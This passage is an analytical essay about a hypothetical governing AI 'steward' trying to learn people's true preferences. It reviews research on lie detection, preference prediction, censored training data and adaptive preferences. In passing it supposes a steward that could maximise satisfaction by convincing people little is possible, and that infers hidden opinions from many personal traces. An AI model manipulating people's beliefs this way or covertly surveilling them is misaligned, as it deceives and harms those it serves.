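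Participants may have been choosing how an AI should behave instead of how much money they would accept. This isn't preference falsification, because nobody rewarded or punished them for rejecting offers, and it doesn't look much like strategic misreporting. A steward needs to know both how people want an AI to behave and what they would accept themselves. If it used their choices during training to predict what people would accept in ordinary life, it would expect them to give up more money for fairness than they would.

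Not everyone will teach an AI to be fair. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

### A dollar left on the table

An AI can change what people do even when they have nobody to impress or teach. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran four online studies with 1,305 people. Most of the studies were based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969.

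A participant can take two boxes, A and B, or only Box B. Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI predicted that she would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. The AI has already made its prediction, so the contents can no longer change, but she doesn't know what it predicted.

| Her choice | AI predicted only Box B | AI predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
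| Only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $4 | $1 |

She gets a dollar more by taking both boxes, whatever Box B contains. This is causal reasoning, which is based on what her choice can still change. In evidential reasoning, her choice is a clue to what the AI predicted. If the AI is good at predicting her, taking only Box B suggests that it holds $3, and taking both suggests that Box B is empty.

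In the first study, 41 of 100 people gave up the guaranteed dollar when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had filled Box B. In the second study, with 601 people, 42 per cent gave it up after chatting with an AI about their decisions, 45 per cent did so without the chat, and about 15 per cent did so when the box was filled at random. Some people therefore gave up the dollar even when the box was filled at random, perhaps because they misunderstood the game, and the AI accounts for an extra 15 to 30 percentage points.

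No AI had predicted anything. In the first study, the program always put $3 in Box B, so everyone who left the dollar behind received $3 instead of $4.

A participant in this experiment says nothing about herself, so she can't be lying. She also can't influence the AI, whose prediction is already fixed. Believing in the prediction changes only what she does. But someone who saw her turn down a free dollar might wrongly conclude that she didn't want it. A steward that can't trust people's words may also struggle to learn what they want from their actions, because its presence could change those actions too.

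Naito and Shirado argue that the AI moved people towards evidential reasoning, but their figures only partly fit this explanation. Suppose a participant thinks the AI is right with probability q. Under evidential reasoning, taking only Box B is worth 3q dollars on average, and taking both boxes is worth q + 4(1 − q), or 4 − 3q. Taking one box is therefore better only if q is more than two-thirds. Participants thought, on average, that the AI would be right about 62 or 63 per cent of the time, which is below that threshold, and those who took one box did not rate it significantly higher than those who took both. Some participants surely trusted the AI more than the average. Others may have gone along with the prediction without weighing the odds.

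People who scored higher on a measure of AI literacy were more likely to leave the dollar behind, so ignorance of AI doesn't seem to explain the result. Predictions by human experts can have this effect too. In a study of imagined decisions, such as whether to attend another job interview, people gave up the equivalent of the dollar in 11 per cent of choices when there was no prediction, 27 per cent when an AI had made one, and 37 per cent when human experts had.

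In the last study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result after each one. The AI always predicted that one group would take both boxes, so people in that group who took only Box B got nothing. Fewer of them took only Box B over the rounds, but 31 per cent still did in the final round, twice the share in the earlier study with a random generator. Across both groups, the AI's accuracy rose from 51 to 59 per cent, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. Ordinary learning could produce much of it, because people who keep finding an empty box have good reason to start taking the dollar. Still, a steward that judged how well it understood people by how often it predicted them correctly could overestimate its understanding when people had merely adapted to it.

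### Telling a machine what you would not tell a person

All these experiments suggest that people behave less naturally around an AI. On embarrassing subjects, though, people often seem more candid with one.

Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three experiments by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. In the first, 965 people imagined having a problem such as a large credit card debt. Most preferred to discuss it with a human adviser if medical bills had caused it, but with an AI adviser if the cause was embarrassing, such as frivolous spending. In another experiment, people described an embarrassing problem of their own to an adviser, and the researchers paid them more for disclosing more. Participants tried to justify their behaviour to human advisers 33 per cent of the time, but to AI advisers only 15 per cent.

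People who have confided in AI give similar reasons. A respondent to Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) wrote that "AI is not people so it's easier". In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 people said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be observing or evaluating them. In the two larger surveys in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents were at least as comfortable discussing money, crime and violence with an AI interviewer as with a human one, but only six people in one survey and none in the other were more comfortable with the AI.

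People may tell a machine more than they should. *Disclose with Care* (2026) found that oversharing was common when a chatbot interviewed 188 people on a sensitive topic. When participants could edit their transcripts afterwards with an AI's help, the transcripts contained less identifying information.

Other studies point the opposite way. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental-health consultation that ended with the question of whether they ever saw or heard things that others didn't. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with a doctor in the room, 4.23 with a doctor typing through a computer, and 3.85 with a chatbot. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Many people in the middle group also seem to have thought they were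 talking to a machine, so it is hard to say whether participants objected to the chatbot or to the screen. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports an experiment, with only 22 participants, in which people told a chatbot more when researchers had presented it as a person.

### What candour costs

These results conflict less if we consider what people risk by telling the truth. Someone who admits to wasting money risks another person's contempt. An AI adviser removes that risk if she believes no human will read what she wrote, but, as So himself warns, the appeal disappears if she thinks one will. A job applicant risks being rejected, which can happen as easily with an AI assessor as with a human one.

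People may also be more comfortable lying for gain to a machine. Treiman and colleagues cite research by Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2022), in which people were more likely to cheat on a coin-tossing task when they reported the result to a machine rather than a human. If people feel less shame in front of a machine, they may find both confessing and cheating easier. A man might tell a steward honestly about his drinking, then overstate his rent to get a larger housing allowance.

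The medical study fits this explanation fairly well, since admitting to hallucinations can lead to a diagnosis and unwanted treatment. But a human doctor can diagnose people too, so the consequences alone don't explain why people preferred the doctor. Alsaad and colleagues think people trusted the chatbot less because they doubted it could be held accountable and worried about their privacy. Karpa's experiment in Kazakhstan suggests such doubts are hard to remove, because promising encryption didn't make people more willing to answer.

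*Study shows AI agent interviewers improve hiring, retention in customer service jobs* reports that applicants in real job interviews were more at ease with an AI interviewer than with human recruiters, and 12 per cent more likely to receive an offer. So people can feel comfortable with a machine even when a job depends on the conversation, though that doesn't mean they are honest with it. The AI also covered more topics, typically nine to the recruiters' five, which may have given applicants more chances to impress.

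Researchers could test directly whether consequences matter by telling a randomly chosen half of participants that their answers would affect a benefit they receive, then having everyone confide in the same chatbot. None of these experiments did this, so the idea that consequences matter remains a plausible guess.

No study has tested an AI with a ruler's power. Participants in the existing studies risked a few cents, a dollar or a place in a research pool, and many only imagined a decision. They could leave at any time, and the AI would not later set their taxes or choose their medical treatment. With more to lose, people might try harder to guess which answers the steward would reward. They might also stop confiding in it. The man who told it about his drinking might have kept quiet if he had known that it would also decide custody of his children.

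## Could superhuman inference see through concealment?

A man who hides his drinking from the steward still buys the bottles, sleeps badly and misses work on Mondays. A system that could put such traces together might not need him to confess. But a system can be good at one kind of inference and bad at others. It might have to judge whether a single statement is a lie, such as the man's claim that his rent has gone up, or infer what one person wants, whatever she says. Or it might only have to estimate how a population divides, for example how many of the people who praise a dam privately oppose it.

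### Catching a lie

People are poor at spotting lies. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) puts their accuracy at about 54 per cent, when guessing would give 50. Software does better. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of attempts to detect lies from words alone, and found a pooled accuracy of 74.4 per cent when half the statements were lies. Trained people who score transcripts by hand, for example on the amount of detail, reach about 70 per cent. Loconte and colleagues therefore suspect a ceiling of 70 to 75 per cent, and don't expect current research habits to raise it.

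Large language models have not so far made the detection of deception more accurate. In the review they did about one point worse than simple statistical methods. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, gave 700 statements to four language models and collected 39,200 judgments. Some versions could consult the academic literature on one of seven theories of deception. Accuracy was 54.5 per cent with the literature and 54.6 per cent without it. The choice of theory did change how often the models called a statement true, which was 32 per cent of the time with one theory and 88 per cent with another.

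These results don't limit what a future system could do. The review covers only text, and its searches ended in March 2025. Only 12 of the reports in its statistical analysis used large language models, mostly by asking them for a verdict without training them for the task. Smaller language models did 3.5 points better than the simple methods, and Miah and colleagues got their best text results from large models they had trained on examples of lies.

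Voices and faces might help too, though the evidence is mixed. On 121 video clips from real trials, one of the programs that Miah and colleagues tested was right 64 per cent of the time from the words alone and 83 per cent with sound and picture added. But the people who compiled the clips had used the verdicts to decide who was lying, so a program could score well by predicting what juries would decide. When volunteers lied on instruction about people they knew, adding sound and picture reduced the same program's accuracy from 64 per cent to 60.

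Some of the published accuracy figures are probably too high. Only about one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could fully check. Accuracy fell by up to five points when researchers tested a program on new data, and some programs that could spot false opinions did no better than chance on false intentions. The most popular data set pairs genuine hotel reviews from TripAdvisor with fakes written by paid workers, so software trained on it may partly learn to tell TripAdvisor users from paid workers.

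A steward could also check what people say against evidence. Markowitz and Levine point out that the two best ways to detect a lie are evidence and confessions, and that their tests allowed neither. A steward could compare the man's claim about his rent with his landlord's bank records, and it would catch many lies about facts this way without any talent for reading people. But there is no such record for a preference, so if a farmer says she likes the dam, the steward can't look up whether she does.

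### Predicting a person

A steward could try to predict the farmer's opinion from everything else it knows about her, instead of judging whether she is honest. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, and language models then predicted their answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The figures below are from the version of November 2026.

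| What the prediction used | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts such as age | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| A model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

People repeated their own earlier answers only 79.5 per cent of the time, so the best model came within about four points of the most one could reasonably expect. That is a remarkable result for a two-hour interview and some questionnaires. But what people said about themselves predicted their later answers better than their actions. The interviews and surveys didn't improve predictions of the choices people made in economic games for real money.

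High accuracy can also mislead. If 90 per cent of a town likes the dam, a program that guesses "likes it" for everyone will be right 90 per cent of the time but find no opponents. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds a similar pattern in personality predictions, where many models had low average errors because they stayed near the population average. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, simulated members of a Dutch survey panel using their answers from before 2023. The simulations improved the match with the overall spread of later answers but were of limited use for predicting individuals.

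The most relevant evidence on concealment comes from clues that people don't know they are giving. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could identify about 2,000 Reddit users as Republicans or Democrats from their comments on subjects other than politics. On the scale used, random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The model scored 0.61 from a user's comments in one forum. Combining its guesses across forums and keeping only the most confident ones raised the score to 0.80. The revealing words included "Taylor Swift" and "Tesla". Removing any text that might be openly political made little difference.

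An old model did this from a few dozen short texts, and newer models have surpassed it. A steward might have a lifetime of someone's texts. But the Reddit users were not hiding their politics. Lee and colleagues picked them because other partisans had approved of their comments in a Republican or a Democratic forum. Lukewarm partisans would presumably have been harder to classify, and someone trying to hide her politics might avoid the subjects that reveal them.

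The same problem affects all of these studies, because researchers can only score a prediction against an answer they already have. Park and colleagues checked their predictions against what people told a survey. If their method had predicted that a frightened Russian would tell a pollster she supported the war, and she did, the prediction would have counted as correct whatever she thought. A steward that trained itself to predict people's answers could become extremely accurate about their public preferences without learning anything about their private ones.

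### Words and choices

Economists have long preferred to infer what people want from what they choose rather than from what they say, an approach called revealed preference. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two as ways of instructing an AI. In the study, 267 Americans chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices and another received that person's instructions, and each predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs.

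The copy given the person's choices was right 74 per cent of the time, the copy given the person's written instructions 71 per cent, and a copy given no information about the person 65 per cent. Two well-chosen decisions were as useful as the full instructions. When Claude wrote the instructions itself, after seeing the person's choices, accuracy was 73 per cent, so the information can be put into words, but people have trouble doing it. People also couldn't tell which copy predicted them better. Leaving out ties, 56 per cent picked the right one, which is not significantly different from chance.

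So people can misinform a steward without meaning to. It could correct some of that by watching what they do, but the gains were small in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which studied 1,396 people who had said which qualities they valued in an AI's answers and then rated 29,347 answers. Information about an individual improved predictions of her choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people like in general improved them by 1.11 points. People differed consistently in what they rewarded, especially in how long they liked answers to be, but half of them had held six conversations or fewer, too few to measure those differences well. A steward with years of data could probably measure them.

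Chen and colleagues also found that concrete requests were more informative than general priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, but how people ranked abstract qualities did not predict how much they cared about length. A steward might therefore learn more by asking the farmer what she would change about the dam than by asking how much she values progress.

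People's words and choices sometimes conflict, and better prediction doesn't settle which to follow. A man may ask the steward to help him stop drinking and order whisky an hour later. When Ellis and Huang gave AI models a person's instructions and her past choices, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 49 per cent. They suggest that the difference comes from how the two companies train their models. A steward's makers would similarly decide, perhaps without noticing, whether it treats the man's request for help or his order for whisky as what he wants.

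People can also hide their preferences when they make choices. Nobody in the lottery experiment had a reason to hide a taste for risk, but people who know that a steward reads their purchases can buy things for show, just as they can say things for show. Some people change their behaviour merely because they think an AI has predicted it.

### Counting people without identifying them

A steward that wants to build the right dam needs to know how many farmers are against it, but doesn't have to know what each one thinks. A fairly bad lie detector can be good enough to estimate that number.

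Suppose 1,000 people praise the dam, and 100 of them secretly oppose it. The steward's detector classifies 74.4 per cent of each group correctly, so it wrongly flags 25.6 per cent of the sincere people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people concealing opposition | 74 | 26 |
| 900 sincere people | 230 | 670 |

The detector flags about 305 people, of whom only 74, or 24 per cent, are concealing anything. If the steward confronted all of them, it would wrongly accuse about three people for each one it caught. It would make fewer mistakes by assuming that everybody was sincere, since 90 per cent are.

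The total is still informative. If nobody were concealing anything, the steward would expect to flag 256 people. It has flagged about 49 more than that. Replacing a sincere person with a concealer raises the expected number of flags by 0.744 − 0.256, or 0.488, so the extra 49 flags imply 100 concealers. In general, if f is the share of people flagged, c the share of concealers whom the detector catches and b the share of sincere people whom it wrongly flags, then:

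share concealing = (f − b) / (c − b)

Here that is (0.3048 − 0.256) / (0.744 − 0.256), which is 0.10. The steward is right about the population even though it is wrong about most of the people it flags. With 1,000 people, luck could move the estimate by about six percentage points either way, compared with about 0.2 points with a million.

More data doesn't help if c or b changes without the steward noticing. Suppose the people who oppose the dam learn to sound more natural, until the detector catches only half of them. The detector now flags 50 concealers and the same 230 sincere people. A steward that still believes the detector catches 74.4 per cent of concealers will estimate that 5 per cent of people are concealing, when 10 per cent are. If the steward knew the catch rate had fallen to 50 per cent, the formula would give 10 per cent again.

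Sincere people can also mislead the steward. If talk of lie detection made them nervous, and the detector began to flag 30 per cent of them instead of 25.6 per cent, the steward would estimate that 18 per cent of people were concealing opposition. The share of sincere people that real detectors flag may be quite unstable. In the models that Markowitz and Levine tested, it changed depending on which theories the models looked up.

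Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, use similar arithmetic to argue that AI can't give dictators a perfect police state. If ten people in a million threaten the regime, a system that is 99 per cent accurate will catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. They say no amount of processing power can change this. That goes too far, because the false alarms come from the 1 per cent error rate, which better evidence might reduce. If the system wrongly flagged only one person in a million, it would flag about eleven people, ten of them real threats. Their argument is also about finding rare individuals, which a steward that only wants to know what people think doesn't need to do.

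Another way to estimate a population's views is to simulate it. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, gave language models descriptions of 3,268 adults in Chile, France and Brazil and had them choose between the same pairs of policies that the real people had compared. The simulated citizens' preferences varied only 0.4 to 10.5 per cent as much as the real ones. Swapping the order of the two policies changed between 12 and 31 per cent of the choices. Explaining to the model which end of the political scale was left and which was right made the divisions between the two sides more realistic, but the preferences still varied too little.

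A steward that relied on such a simulation would see far more agreement than there was, even if every citizen had been honest with it. These models were fairly small, and nobody had trained them for the task. Park and colleagues' trained model removed about 69 per cent of the distortion that simulations based on demographic facts produced, so it seems better methods can reduce this weakness.

### When everyone behaves alike

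The formula stops working when c equals b. If the detector flags 25.6 per cent of both concealers and sincere people, it will flag 25.6 per cent of the population however many people are concealing something. This is pooling, as when the cities sent Nero their prizes whether or not they liked his music.

The rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence shows why intelligence doesn't help. Suppose the steward sees a person behave in some way:

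new odds that she is concealing = old odds × (chance a concealer behaves this way / chance a sincere person does)

If the two chances are equal, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose everyone attends the opening of the dam and applauds for two minutes. A more powerful computer could measure the applause more finely, but it would find no difference if opponents and supporters clapped in exactly the same way. The steward would need a different signal, one that opponents can't or won't imitate.

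Opponents of the dam will imitate its supporters if they expect to lose more by being exposed than by pretending. Suppose an opponent would pay $10 to avoid praising the dam. She will praise it if she expects to lose $1,000 worth of water when the steward discovers her opinion, but will say what she thinks if she expects to lose only $5. Supporters could prove their sincerity by giving up $5,000 worth of land for the reservoir, which she would not do, but many sincere supporters could not afford to do it either. A feared ruler therefore has only a few, expensive signals left that distinguish supporters from opponents.

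A reputation for insight can make people hide what they think, just as fear can. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that governments gain obedience by making surveillance seem more capable than it is, because people censor themselves when they think they might be watched. People who believed that a steward could read them perfectly might be careful about what they revealed even where it could not.

### Learning from a censored country

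AI systems learn about people largely from what people write, and people write less of what they think under censorship. The political scientist Eddie Yang has studied the consequences in China. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, trained the same kind of language software separately on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, and on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China often blocks. The two versions learned very different associations with words such as "democracy" and "freedom".

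Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, describes an "authoritarian data problem". The more a government represses people, the less useful information their posts contain, and the worse an AI trained on those posts will perform. He finds that censorship software becomes less accurate as repression increases, especially in political crises. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, reports that Yang tested this with 10 million posts from the social network Weibo and a program that a Chinese social media company uses to score how politically sensitive a post is. Training on more of the censored posts hardly improved accuracy, but training on posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China did not censor, improved it significantly.

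In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026) doubts that foreign posts can fill the gap. People in China use puns, words that sound alike and cultural references that rarely appear on Western sites, and they keep inventing new ones. During the 2022 protests against Covid restrictions, protesters held up blank sheets of paper. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist who hopes that dissidents will stay ahead of the machines, but he reports that China's platforms still need human reviewers for ambiguous cases.

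Yang's results are good evidence that fear damages the data, but his software only had to recognise forbidden posts, which is a narrower task than a steward's. A system could miss a new pun and still infer from a person's other behaviour that she was unhappy with the government. General-purpose language models were also trained on far more uncensored text than a Chinese company's filter was, and may be better at recognising puns.

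That breadth doesn't protect them completely. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language documents in a large public training collection closely matched articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent. When the researchers trained a small model on another 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese became more favourable to the government almost 80 per cent of the time. Across 37 countries, commercial models gave more favourable answers about governments that controlled the media more tightly when asked in the country's own language. The researchers note that this last result is a correlation, and that each piece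 of evidence could have a more innocent explanation.

A steward could therefore start with a distorted picture of what people in repressive countries want. It could correct some of the distortion with data from freer places, as Yang's software did with Twitter. But if it governed everyone, and people everywhere had become careful about what they said, there would be no freer place to get data from. A reader of Farrell's essay recalls an old joke that when communism has conquered the world, the Soviets will keep Finland capitalist so that somebody knows what things cost.

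### How far could a steward get?

A steward has a better chance of seeing through concealment than the record of lie detectors suggests. Pooling defeats it only if concealers behave exactly like sincere people in everything it can observe, and people are not that good at acting. After the Shanghai purge of 2006, for example, people seem to have guarded only the answers they thought were dangerous.

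A detector that is nearly useless for judging individuals can still be used to estimate how common concealment is in a large population. Suppose it flags 26.6 per cent of concealers and 25.6 per cent of sincere people. If 10 per cent of ten million people were concealing something, the steward could estimate that share with a margin of error of about three percentage points, provided the steward knew both rates exactly.

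Weak clues can also add up to strong evidence about one person. If each of 101 clues is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote of them will be right about 98 per cent of the time, as long as their errors are independent. A steward might have thousands of clues, from word choice and music to travel and spending. The farmer doesn't know which of them matter, could hardly fake them all for a lifetime, and can't change what she did before the steward existed.

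Her body might also reveal what she thinks. Markowitz and Levine report that polygraphs, eye tracking and brain scans have produced mixed or middling results as lie detectors, and they may be detecting fear or effort, which an honest but nervous person also feels. Still, people don't choose their brain activity the way they choose their words. If a much better scanner could detect whether she likes the dam, clapping like everybody else would no longer hide her opinion, though the scanner could not find an opinion she had never formed.

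People would try to adapt, and Anastasopoulos and Lian expect citizens to acquire better tools of their own over time. A woman who can't disguise her writing style might have an AI rewrite her messages to sound like a contented neighbour's. Her spending and sleep would be harder to disguise. A steward that never acted against individuals would give people less reason to study its methods, because nothing would happen to those whose real views it discovered.

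Clues that are all wrong for the same reason are a more serious problem. A farmer may sincerely support the dam but come from a valley where most people oppose it. Her slang, music, friends and newspaper all suggest that she opposes it too. The steward may have a hundred such clues, but they all reflect where she grew up, and a hundred more of the same kind would only make it more confident in the wrong conclusion.

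The steward would also have to measure how often its detector was wrong, which requires testing it on people whose private views are already known. Researchers do this by telling volunteers to lie or by studying people who have declared their politics, but neither group necessarily resembles people who have spent years hiding an opinion from a ruler. A tiny error in the measured rate could ruin the estimate for ten million people. If the detector flagged 25.6 per cent of sincere people but the steward believed it flagged 25.7, the steward would conclude that nobody was concealing anything.

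The steward could correct such a mistake without knowing many people's secrets. A single referendum on the dam would be enough, if voters trusted the ballot to be secret even from the steward. If the steward had estimated that 5 per cent of people opposed the dam and 10 per cent voted against it, the steward would know that its detector was missing some opponents. It could then correct its estimates for other questions too, at least until people changed how they hid their views.

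## What would a perfect reader of minds still not know?

Suppose the steward can read every thought as a person has it, so it no longer needs a detector. The farmer who praises the dam couldn't hide that she opposes it. Pooling would end too, because the steward could distinguish people who applaud alike but think differently. It would know everybody's private preferences. But it might not know what people would prefer if they had heard other arguments or had more options, and it might have trouble telling a person's wishes from her mistakes.

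### Objections that nobody hears

Kuran's 1989 model takes private preferences as given, but in his 1995 book he argues that lies told in public gradually change them. In *Private Truths, Public Lies*, a review of the book for The New Republic, Sunstein explains one way this can happen. Believing something that everybody else finds stupid or offensive is distressing, so a dissenter may come to share their view.

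The other way takes longer and depends on what people hear. A woman who pretends to support the dam has to give reasons, so she repeats that it will prevent floods and keeps quiet about the cracks she has seen in the rock. This knowledge falsification leaves her neighbours with more reasons to support the dam and fewer to oppose it. An objection is "unthinkable" when people who voice it lose their good name, and it may eventually become "unthought", meaning that it no longer occurs to people.

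Suppose 60 people in a village of 100 know about the cracks, but only one in four of them dares to tell their children. In the next generation 15 people know, and in the one after that about four. A steward that read the grandchildren's minds would find that almost all of them sincerely supported the dam.

A steward that had been reading minds since the grandparents' time would do much better, because it would have learned of the dam's cracks from 60 memories and could have told everyone. Perfect mind reading therefore prevents this kind of ignorance as long as somebody still knows the truth. It helps less with an objection that nobody has thought of, and people who know that the steward reads minds may avoid thinking of any. They can leave a critical pamphlet unopened, or change the subject when a friend mentions the dam.

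One of Kuran's main examples is caste in India. In his account, members of every caste, including the lowest, punish anyone who expresses discontent. People who hate the system could in principle leave together and found a colony without castes, but nobody leaves because whoever goes first risks ostracism. A reader of minds would find their hatred, but Kuran also thinks that many people never came to hate the system. He cites evidence that Hindu ideology "has made many treat their wretched existence as natural".

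The evidence for this second claim is fairly weak. A low-caste labourer had good reason to tell a landlord or a visiting scholar that his position was fair, whether or not he thought so, and by Kuran's own theory such statements are unreliable. Rasmusen complains that Kuran makes little use of the formal model in the chapters on caste and the other cases, where numerical examples would have sharpened the argument. Some historians also think that caste took its rigid form only under British rule, in which case centuries of silence contributed less to it.

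Not everybody stopped thinking of objections. In 1936 B. R. Ambedkar, a jurist born into an untouchable caste, wrote *Annihilation of Caste* as a speech for a Hindu reform group whose members were all from upper castes. The group withdrew its invitation after reading an advance copy. According to the novelist Arundhati Roy's *The Doctor and the Saint*, he published the speech as a pamphlet, Gandhi publicly disputed it, and it has since sold millions of copies, mostly through small publishers and informal networks.

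The withdrawn invitation fits Kuran's account, but the sales do not. However, Ambedkar had studied in New York and London, and Kuran expects people to lose sight of alternatives most easily in a society closed to outside ideas. The case shows that people suppressed arguments against caste, but it is much less clear that those arguments disappeared from their minds.

### Wanting only what is possible

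The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when a person stops wanting something because she can't have it, without deciding to stop. Suppose the farmer's daughter hoped to become an engineer, learned that the college took only boys, and now wants to stay on the farm. The steward reads her mind and finds no regret, and she isn't lying to anyone.

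A person's contentment is a doubtful guide to how well she is doing. Suppose she once wanted ten things and had five of them. If she stops wanting four of the things she can't get, the share of her wants that are satisfied rises from 50 per cent to 83 per cent, even though nothing in her life has improved. A steward that tried to maximise this share could succeed by convincing people that very little was possible.

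One could reply that the steward should respect what she wants anyway. Sending her to college against her will, because she would have wanted to go had her life been different, would be treating her like a child. This charge of paternalism is stronger because circumstances shape everyone's wants. Sunstein makes a related argument against Kuran in The New Republic, that private preferences are themselves products of family, neighbourhood and public argument. A racist may have picked up his private views at home and be ashamed of them, so that what he says in public is closer to what he thinks is right. A steward that could read both the prejudice and the shame would still have to decide which to count.

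Adaptation can also be good for people. A man who loses the use of his legs and comes to love chess is better off than one who spends his life longing to play football, and it would be cruel to tell him that his pleasure doesn't count. So the steward can't discount every want that circumstances have shaped.

It could instead open the college to girls and see whether the daughter applies. Nobody would force her to go, and the steward would learn something it could not find in her thoughts, because she had stopped considering the question. The test is imperfect, because she may feel it is too late if she is forty by then, and a new option can create a want that wasn't there before. It also costs money, so the steward would have to choose which options to offer without knowing which ones people would want if they were available.

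### What people think that others think

Opinions also depend on what people believe about one another. Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues tested this in *Endogenous Popularity* (2023), using four Russian surveys between November 2020 and September 2021. About two-thirds of Russians supported Putin at the time, a clear majority but much lower than a few years earlier, so the researchers could describe his popularity favourably or unfavourably without lying.

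One group was asked only how far they supported the president's activities. A second group was first told that two-thirds of Russians supported him, a stable, strong majority. A third was first told that "only" two-thirds did, the lowest level in recent years. The favourable description had no detectable effect in any survey. The table shows the effect of the unfavourable one.

| Survey | Support with no description | Change after the unfavourable description, in points |
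|---|---|---|
| November 2020, face to face | 63% | −8 |
| June 2021, online | 52% | −6 |
| August 2021, online | 56% | −11 |
| September 2021, face to face | 67% | −7 |
| August 2021, list experiment | 56% | −12 |

The last row matters most for a reader of minds. The unfavourable description seems to have changed at least some people's minds, because support fell by about the same amount in the list experiment as when interviewers asked directly. If the description had only made people feel safer about admitting a dislike they already had, support should not have fallen in the list experiment, which already protected people who disliked him. The undercounting in Russian lists should be similar with and without the description, so it probably doesn't explain the drop.

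The list result has a margin of error of about eight points, so some of the drop in the direct answers could still have come from people who stopped pretending. In the working paper that preceded the article, Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2022) report that 403 people said directly that they supported none of three foreign leaders, then said they supported all four people on a list of those three and Putin. The researchers removed such inconsistent answers, which came from about 11 per cent of the sample, under a rule they had set before running the survey.

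Firm supporters hardly changed their answers. In the large August survey, the share who "mainly" supported Putin fell from 43 to 34 per cent, while the share who "completely" supported him fell only from 13 to 11. The experiment doesn't show whether the change lasted beyond the interview, or why the weaker supporters changed their answers. They may have taken other people's doubts as evidence that he was governing badly, or they may just like to agree with those around them.

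Buckley and colleagues suggest that the favourable description had no effect because it contained no new information. But they also cite a survey from December 2021 in which only about 42 per cent of Russians thought that most citizens supported the president, so the description should have been new to many people.

The steward's difficulty is that its own announcements would help form the opinions it reads. Suppose that 30 per cent of people support the dam and 30 per cent oppose it, whatever others think, while the other 40 per cent sincerely side with whatever they believe is the majority. If the steward announces that 70 per cent support the dam, the 40 per cent will support it too, and the announcement will come true. An announcement of 30 per cent support would come true in the same way, and a perfect reading of everyone's mind afterwards would confirm whichever figure the steward had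 announced.

The steward could say nothing, but then the 40 per cent would rely on rumour. It could also read how these people form their opinions and correctly conclude that they have no independent view of the dam. That would be useful to know, but the steward still wouldn't know whether to build it.

### Telling wishes from mistakes

People don't always act in ways that get them what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an observer could work out what a person wants from her behaviour without knowing how rational she is. They write π for her policy, which is what she would do in every situation, R for what she wants, and p for her planner, which is the way she turns wants into actions, including her biases. Any pair (p, R) that satisfies p(R) = π counts as an explanation of her behaviour.

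The trouble is that too many pairs do. Suppose the farmer never applies for a grant that would buy her a new pump.

| What she wants | How she turns wants into actions |
|---|---|
| To leave the form blank | Perfectly rationally |
| The pump | Sensibly, except that she puts off paperwork |
| Nothing at all | By fixed habits that ignore her wants |
| To fill in the form | By always choosing whatever suits her worst |

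All four explanations fit. More observation wouldn't show which is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer can already predict everything she does. Without an assumption about her rationality, the observer can't even find a safe way to act on her behalf. Whatever it does, she might want things that would make its mistake at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Every explanation must reproduce the farmer's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The first, third and fourth explanations add only a line or two to that program, for example that she wants to do exactly what she does, so they are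 among the simplest possible.

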